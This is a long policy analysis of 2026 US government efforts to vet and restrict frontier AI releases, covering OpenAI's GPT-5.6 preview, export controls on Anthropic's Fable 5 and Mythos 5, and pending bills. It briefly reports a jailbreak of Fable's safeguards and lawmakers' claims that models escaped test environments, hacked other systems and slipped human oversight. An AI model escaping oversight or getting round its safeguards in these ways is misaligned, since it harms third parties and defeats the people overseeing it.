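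The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him since the previous evening. One source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who fear AI will cause a catastrophe.

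Politico reported that Sacks feared the voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. But that same week, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged the president to require government testing and approval of powerful models before their release.

An industry source questioned what expertise the Treasury had in software security and asked whether a 90-day government review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to hand over models so early, according to a repost by Puresource News.

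The law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* on 26 May that opponents of the order were making heavy-handed intervention more likely. They accepted that a 90-day window would slow participating companies and that a secret NSA benchmark would let officials favour some firms. But they argued that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would hastily improvise its response to the next dangerous model. One month later, officials were approving OpenAI's customers under a procedure with no published rules.

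The cancellation probably did not cause that. Wiles took charge of a group that included Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and worked to revive the order. Trump signed it in private on 2 June, only twelve days late. If he had signed the draft on 21 May, its 60-day deadline for the new process would have fallen on 20 July, still after OpenAI's launch.

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the draft with the signed order and found that the final text cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. BGR also found that the final text added the commerce secretary by title to the list of officials to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST.

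According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models, while others pushed to make the testing mandatory. The May draft was already voluntary and limited to advanced models. Sacks may have kept officials from removing those terms, but judging by the published texts, he gained only the 60 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle by delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

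### Which offices wanted what

Much of the disagreement inside the administration was about which agency would do the testing. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Kahn, the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its leading role, while the intelligence agencies wanted the work for themselves. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) notes that CAISI deleted the details of its 5 May agreements with developers from its website within days of announcing them.

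Few of the officials involved explained their positions under their own names.

| Person or office | Reported position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Nothing that would endanger America's lead over China | His public remarks |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Against "picking winners and losers"; later led the effort to revive the order | Her public post; press reports |
| Treasury, under Bessent | Wanted the order signed | Press reports; the order gives the Treasury a lead role |
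| Commerce, under Lutnick | CAISI should lead evaluations; all relevant agencies should test and approve GPT-5.6 | Press reports; an unnamed source on GPT-5.6 |
| Intelligence agencies | Wanted responsibility for evaluations | Press reports; the order lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers |
| Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy | Only a small group of approved partners should get GPT-5.6 at first | Unnamed sources; OpenAI confirmed a government request |
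| Some staff of the National Economic Council and the vice president | Receptive to the campaign against the May draft | Unnamed sources, in Semafor |

The signed order favoured the intelligence agencies over Commerce, which makes Lutnick's part in the June talks harder to explain. He reportedly insisted on approval from every relevant agency, and the dispute over who should do the vetting may have been the reason. Several agencies claimed that role and had no shared process, so a launch that satisfied only one could still have angered the others.

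### The statement that companies need no permission

According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official denied in July that OpenAI needed or received permission for its public launch and said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Another statement from the White House is hard to reconcile with this. During the preview, a White House official told The Washington Post that the administration had approved OpenAI's list after excluding a handful of entities outside the United States, according to extracts from the newspaper's *OpenAI says the U.S. government will vet users*. Altman described it similarly on X: "I just dont like the idea of the government picking the customers". Both White House officials spoke anonymously.

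The official who denied giving permission said that Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing and that companies take part in tests and meetings voluntarily. On this view, officials only advised OpenAI, which chose to ask for the government's opinion on its customers and to follow it. This explanation does not settle whether OpenAI could realistically have refused.

The order supports this explanation only in part. Its licensing clause prevents agencies from basing a mandatory scheme on section 3, but a later clause in the Federal Register text leaves their other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used one of those powers to require a federal licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

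The July statement is easier to defend if it referred only to the public launch, since no law required OpenAI to get permission for that. But the official also claimed that companies alone decide the scope of a release, and the administration had removed names from the customer list that set the scope of the preview.

Sacks, who still co-led Trump's council of science and technology advisers, also treated the restrictions as a real change of policy. In a post on X after the limited launch, he recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation". "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

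## The case for a legal power to block releases and the case against informal licensing

Critics outside the administration disagreed about what was wrong with its approach to powerful AI models. Some thought the government had too little power, because no law let it stop a company from releasing an unsafe model. Others thought officials had already begun to license models without a law, published rules or any way to appeal. Several were writing about the executive order or about Anthropic's models, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to anyone.

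### The case for a power to stop a release

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can decline to take part in the review. CSIS described the order as "light-touch" and wrote that the administration had little desire to regulate the industry. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that a voluntary order was too weak. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, pointed out that no federal agency had clear authority to intervene when something went wrong.

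Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release, under a law with published criteria. That same month, Roytburg and Nolan reported, Anthropic disputed the export controls that had forced it to withdraw its newest models. These positions are compatible, because a company can want Congress to create a power to block releases and still object when officials block them by other means.

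The author Robert Wright argued in a Washington Post essay for slowing advanced AI. Testing alone, as in OpenAI's blueprint, cannot slow it.

Pressure for binding rules grew over the summer. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking that any new law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories also wanted compulsory independent audits and opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They thought companies' recent voluntary commitments to be more open would go only as far as the companies allowed.

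The letter does not mention a power to block releases. The government could enforce a standard by fining a company after a release, so the letter supports binding rules more clearly than it supports a veto.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made a related argument that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. A common rule would also reduce the commercial risk of holding back a dangerous model, since a company that does so on its own may lose customers to a competitor that releases one.

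Supporters of legislation often cited recent accidents. The coalition mentioned models escaping human oversight and companies that had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Representative Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

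These accidents are a good argument for government oversight, but a veto that covers only public releases would come too late to prevent harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it. Preventing such accidents would require rules about how companies test and use models internally. The case for blocking public releases depends more on misuse, such as criminals using a model to break into computer systems. Misuse was also what worried officials about Mythos and Sol.

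### The complaint about informal licensing

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had called OpenAI's blueprint reasonable, is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He argued that Washington had been licensing AI informally since Mythos, without transparency and with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan quoted both men in their report on the GPT-5.6 preview.

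Iwry made his comment before that report. His description fits the export controls on Anthropic better than it fits the request to OpenAI, because the Commerce Department imposed the controls under a law written for another purpose, while OpenAI described the request as voluntary. Ball's description fits both cases.

An ordinary licensing law sets out what applicants must prove, who decides, how long the decision can take and where applicants can appeal. Officials published none of this for the June preview. A company they removed from OpenAI's customer list would have had no stated reason to contest and no one to appeal to. Another developer with a strong model nearly ready could only guess whether officials would intervene, based on what had happened to Mythos and Sol. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that such a system could let the government discriminate between companies, leaving those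 it kept out of the market with no legal remedy.

Before the executive order existed, Ball discussed the administration's reported plans to vet models with the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein in Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026), a podcast episode from 8 May. They also discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority, which is the gap Trahan wanted Congress to fill.

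Frazier and Rozenshtein set out their own view in "AI Governance by Phone Call", an essay on the cancelled signing ceremony in May. Rozenshtein now works at Anthropic, on leave from his university, according to his Lawfare biography. The essay defends the voluntary review in the draft order but acknowledges several drawbacks. Companies that officials did not choose as trusted partners might be less prepared for new cyberattacks. CAISI might not have enough staff to review every model in time, since developers had recently released six models in three months, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out. A voluntary programme could also become the template for a compulsory one.

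They still thought these drawbacks were acceptable, because the alternative was access through back channels on terms that officials set case by case. Ball had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein added that uncertainty could hurt the AI companies' sales, because large businesses and operators of critical infrastructure might hesitate to use the latest models if nobody could tell them how risky the models were.

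Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a less favourable analysis of the signed order, focusing on the stage at which a developer shares a covered frontier model with trusted partners. The order does not limit how long this stage lasts, so the government and a developer could agree never to release a model to the public. The trusted partners would then keep their privileged access indefinitely, and the NSA would have started the process with a decision made under a secret procedure.

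The order could therefore be too weak, as Beyer complained, and also give officials too much influence, as the Just Security analysis warned. It gives officials no way to stop a release if the developer declines to take part, but if the developer does, they gain a say in who gets the model, and no published rule limits how they use it. A careless developer has the most reason to stay out, so the scheme is likely to constrain cooperative companies more than dangerous ones.

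### Whether these critics oppose all licensing

In these statements, none of the four critics of informal licensing endorsed a formal licensing system or said that Congress should never create one. Their views on related questions differ.

Ball accepts that the government should see powerful models early. Before the executive order, he and Frazier called for a "kick the tires" period in which officials could examine a model before its release. His praise for OpenAI's blueprint also suggests that he is comfortable with a federal test that carries no veto. It is unclear from that praise whether he would accept a veto held by a civilian agency under public rules.

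Iwry uses the word "backdoor" to object to how the government acquired its power, which implies that Congress should have decided the matter openly. He could hold that view and either support or oppose a licensing law.

Frazier and Rozenshtein's position is clearer. They defended a scheme that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and they listed the chance that it would become mandatory among its drawbacks, which suggests some reluctance about a veto. But they also wrote that while the administration remained open to "policy by phone call", stability would "have to come from Congress", and they preferred regulation that is "well thought out and contestable today" to regulation passed in a panic later. A law with a narrow blocking power, clear criteria and a right of appeal could meet that description.

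Ball, Iwry, Frazier and Rozenshtein complained mostly about missing rules, which Congress could supply. Such rules would probably not have satisfied David Sacks, who had opposed even the voluntary review.

### Whether a lawful veto would be better than none

Amodei's side and Ball's side could both reject the June procedure because officials used their discretion without published criteria. They could also agree on testing. They may disagree about what should happen when a model fails its test and the developer wants to release it anyway.

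Supporters of a veto can argue that a warning is not enough in that case, because a company under commercial pressure may convince itself that its safeguards will work. A statute could also protect developers by requiring officials to give written reasons, act by a deadline and defend the decision in court, none of which OpenAI could demand in June.

One argument against a veto is that companies needing the government's consent to release their next model would have a reason to please officials on unrelated matters, such as a contract or a public disagreement. Courts can correct an unlawful refusal, but competitors may release better models before a court rules. A company may therefore give in to a demand it could have defeated in court.

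Good criteria are also hard to write. Congress could name a measurable danger, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. But researchers have no agreed measure for some of the gravest risks, including loss of control. If the law used a general phrase such as "unacceptable risk", officials would keep most of the discretion that Ball and Iwry complained about, and their decisions would have legal force.

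A law might not end informal pressure. Officials with a legal power to block releases could still call a chief executive and ask for a delay, and that power would make the request harder to refuse. To replace the June procedure, Congress would need to specify that officials may restrict a release only through a written order under the statute.

Despite these problems, the case for a legal veto is stronger if the alternative is an informal veto rather than none. In June the government had no statutory power to approve OpenAI's launch, but OpenAI still limited it when officials asked. If future administrations would act the same way when a model alarmed them, leaving the power out of the law would not stop them from using it, and companies would lack the deadlines and appeals that a law could provide. This reasoning is weaker for an administration that would otherwise leave developers alone,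 because a statutory veto would then be a new restriction.

The two systems also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. An understaffed agency would delay every model if releases needed its approval, but might let a dangerous model through if it only had the power to block. Ball's worry about unrestrained state power is a stronger objection to requiring approval than to a power to block. The fear of an irreversible catastrophe favours requiring approval, because a model could cause harm before officials had finished reviewing it.

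### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI in early December 2026, which differ on this question. The oldest began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On 23 July they introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, with Obernolte as lead sponsor. Trahan later revised the bill. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

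Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by the same service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

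| Bill | Who could stop a release | On what basis | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government | A judgement that the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government, by withholding approval | The model needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
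| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; an emergency power covers "serious and immediate danger" | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. They wrote that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison is fair in that both require the government's consent, but a statute would give that consent a legal basis, which the June preview lacked. In June, officials also vetted individual customers, whereas Schiff's bill would require approval of the model.

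The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. In an article recommending the bill, the Foundation for American Innovation noted that the July version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Ball works there, but the article is not evidence of his own view. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, also favoured the bill's reliance on outside verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology and that the government should instead rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

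This flexibility may make it hard for developers to predict what would lead the government to block a model, since they would have no binding safety standards to consult. Although the proposal places the fewest day-to-day requirements on developers, it could give officials the most discretion in an emergency unless the bill defines the danger narrowly.

The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators would test them before internal use and before release, so the bill is the best suited to the accidents that Jacobs and the September coalition described. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Maloy said the bill would give companies "clear rules" and bring in outsiders to check their work.

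The bill also goes beyond individual releases. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to the slowdown Wright wrote about.

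The bill's main weakness may be its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would take effect around July 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model before much of the ordinary system of standards and testing existed. The words "serious and immediate danger" would set some limit on this power, and the sponsors have promised due process. Still, critics of informal licensing would have reason to ask how a developer could challenge an emergency order during that period.

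None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm.

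OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three December texts, two of which were only days old, but its June blueprint suggests what it would dislike. OpenAI had asked for federal testing without a veto and for a federal override of state laws on the same risks. The bills would provide for evaluations but add a veto and omit the override. The MONITOR Act conflicts most directly with OpenAI's position because every covered release would need approval. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI powers well beyond the advisory role OpenAI proposed.

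That same week, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The SAFE AI Act's rules on human oversight have a similar aim, but the call does not amount to support for the bill, because in June OpenAI supported some federal standards while opposing a power to block releases.

Any of these proposals would be hard to pass. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help Trahan and Schiff, but Trump would still have to sign a bill unless Congress overrode his veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Beyer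 said in November that its sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

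## Was the review voluntary?

Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's treatment. The White House agreed that it was voluntary, but many journalists did not. Washenko's *OpenAI Will Initially Only Release ChatGPT 5.6 To Government-Approved Customers* (2026) carried the subheading "So much for voluntary review." In Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone*, Whizy Kim counted OpenAI among the labs that officials had "voluntold" what to do.

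"Voluntary" can mean that no law required OpenAI to limit its launch, that nobody threatened to penalise it for refusing, or that it could realistically have refused. The White House used the word in the legal sense, while the journalists mostly doubted that OpenAI could have said no.

### Whether any law required it

No known law or order required OpenAI to hold Sol back. Executive Order 14409 created no mandatory licensing, and officials had not finished its voluntary framework. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models through an export-control letter, but nobody has reported that OpenAI received a similar one. Such letters are confidential, so one could exist without the public knowing. But OpenAI contrasted its position with Anthropic's, which it would have had little reason to do if it had received a letter too.

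Legally, then, the review was voluntary. But OpenAI could have lost its freedom to launch at any moment, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had shown on 12 June that he was willing to restrict a single company's models by letter, with immediate effect.

### How Anthropic lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

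In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. It also told the government several times about the planned release, and officials did not object, according to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further, saying the government had explicitly approved the release.

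On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to make Fable give help that its safeguards should refuse. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also gave Anthropic the option of fixing the jailbreak. Lutnick then called Amodei to say that export controls were coming. A US official told Axios that President Trump had directed him to call (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The letter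 arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites senior White House officials who told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". By the administration's account, Anthropic declined a request, and officials replaced it with an order the same day.

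Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Reuters report in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

American customers could legally have kept using the models, but the rule took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios reported that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

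Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed its grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model on these grounds would stop almost all new releases.

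Anthropic's later tests supported part of this argument. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not everything an attacker might have obtained by similar means. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, on the administration's side, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

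### The export law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. Commerce had regularly used these letters to control American sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

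The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions on which Lutnick relied:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
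- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic probably doesn't export anything when someone abroad uses Fable. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

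Under a different rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. The rule fits Anthropic engineers who handle the weights better than it fits customers who type questions.

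The order's breadth was also hard to justify. Fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence is not an obvious reason to require a licence before a Canadian can use Fable.

Commerce had some arguments on its side. Access to a model may give away part of the technology, because a foreign lab can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export.

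The department did not consult widely before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The NSA was testing Mythos when it lost access along with everyone else, according to Tech Brew.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quoted the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The controls stayed in place until Commerce withdrew them a week later. A developer in Anthropic's position could therefore have a strong legal case and still lose its product for weeks.

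### The terms on which the models returned

The US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told the company its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It also says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

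On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all in the United States, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

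OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6 the same day. Both companies could now offer their newest models only to customers the government had accepted, though only Anthropic was under a legal order.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

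Anthropic published a more detailed list of undertakings:

- give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell officials about them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

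Much of this built on work Anthropic was already doing with the government. But after 30 June, export controls could return if the company broke its commitments, so its cooperation was less voluntary than before.

Lutnick also wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). A week later, the White House said companies neither need nor receive permission to release a model.

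### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Is-informed letter under export law | A request, with no binding order reported |
| Stated reason | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, after a reported jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Who decided | Lutnick, at Trump's direction | Two White House offices made the request; Lutnick wanted agencies to approve the model |
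| Penalty | Criminal and civil penalties for breaking the order | None reported |
| Appeal | Anthropic could apply to Commerce for a licence | No published procedure |
| Duration | 18 days until the controls ended; 14 for selected users of Mythos 5 | 13 days of limited preview |

OpenAI's description of its own case as voluntary rests mainly on the lack of a binding order or stated penalty, which are real differences from Anthropic's case. Agreeing was also easier for OpenAI because it had not yet launched GPT-5.6, while Anthropic had to take Fable away from people already using it.

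Anthropic, however, had slightly better options for appeal. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence and gave Legion something to challenge in court. An informal request gives a company or its customers much less to challenge.

### Whether officials threatened OpenAI

No public account describes an explicit threat. If Lutnick made one, it was most likely during his call to Altman on 24 June, but press accounts only summarize what he said. A warning not to launch without agencies' approval could have been advice about the model's dangers or a hint that the Commerce Department would act.

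Lutnick may not have needed to mention penalties. The day after the Anthropic letter, Axios quoted an administration official saying that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Officials later put GPT-5.6 at about that level. Bloomberg had published the letter on 16 June, so OpenAI could read its terms. In a comment reported by Tom's Hardware, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that the government should not hang a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab.

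The clearest official statement came after Sol's public launch, when Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July (Office of Representative Young Kim, 2026). Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the executive order.

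Kessler had attached a possible penalty to a process that the order describes as voluntary. His answer shows that the head of the bureau responsible for export controls regarded them as a way to make companies cooperate, though it is not evidence of what anyone told OpenAI in June. CEPA, a think tank, published an argument that voluntary schemes may in practice need tools with "real coercive weight", but it criticised how the government had used them on Anthropic.

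An explicit threat therefore remains unproven. OpenAI had good reason to infer one.

### Whether OpenAI could realistically have refused

Fable was the second case in 2026 in which Anthropic refused an official demand and suffered for it. In the first, the Department of War wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but the company would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

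According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts and fears, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

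In June, OpenAI knew that the court had already intervened in that case, but not how the case would end. Anthropic had sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Those 17 days were fast for a court but longer than the whole GPT-5.6 preview. Even if OpenAI had expected to win a similar case, waiting for officials to lift the limits was probably the quicker way to launch.

OpenAI might have received gentler treatment than Anthropic, which had unusually bad relations with the administration. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us". Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5-Cyber also met little resistance on 22 June, two days before Lutnick's call.

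Fear alone probably does not explain OpenAI's consent. The company had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic letter, and it already thought it might have to stagger the launch. It agreed to the limits as a path to a public release, according to the CNN report carried by Hiru News. A company that did not fear officials might still make that bargain, especially if it expected the limits to last only a couple of weeks.

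This earlier cooperation explains the staggered launch better than it explains the customer approvals. OpenAI had not expected those approvals and learned of them only after Commerce had taken Anthropic's models offline. Altman told his staff that cooperation was the best path to a wide release. This also fits either reading, since cooperation may have helped officials resolve their concerns sooner or kept them from stopping the launch.

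The Fable case also showed that taking part in government testing did not protect a company. Anthropic had let officials test the model and told them when it would launch, but still lost it within days. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it needed clear consent from every agency that might object, and Lutnick reportedly wanted OpenAI to get that consent.

OpenAI could have refused, but refusing carried a serious risk that the government would take Sol offline for longer than the preview lasted. Few companies would have considered refusing realistic, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons to agree.

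### The Supreme Court's test for coercion

American courts have faced a similar problem in speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or punish a seller, but it thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers also visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. A distributor stopped selling the listed books.

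The Supreme Court accepted that the distributor could have ignored the notices without breaking the law. It still found that he had not complied voluntarily and held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. Official pressure can therefore violate the Constitution even when the agency has no power to enforce its wishes, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) noted.

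Lower courts disagreed for decades about which kinds of government pressure violate the First Amendment. Lakier argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) that *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) should end that disagreement. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, for pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. It alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if the insurer cut its ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment.

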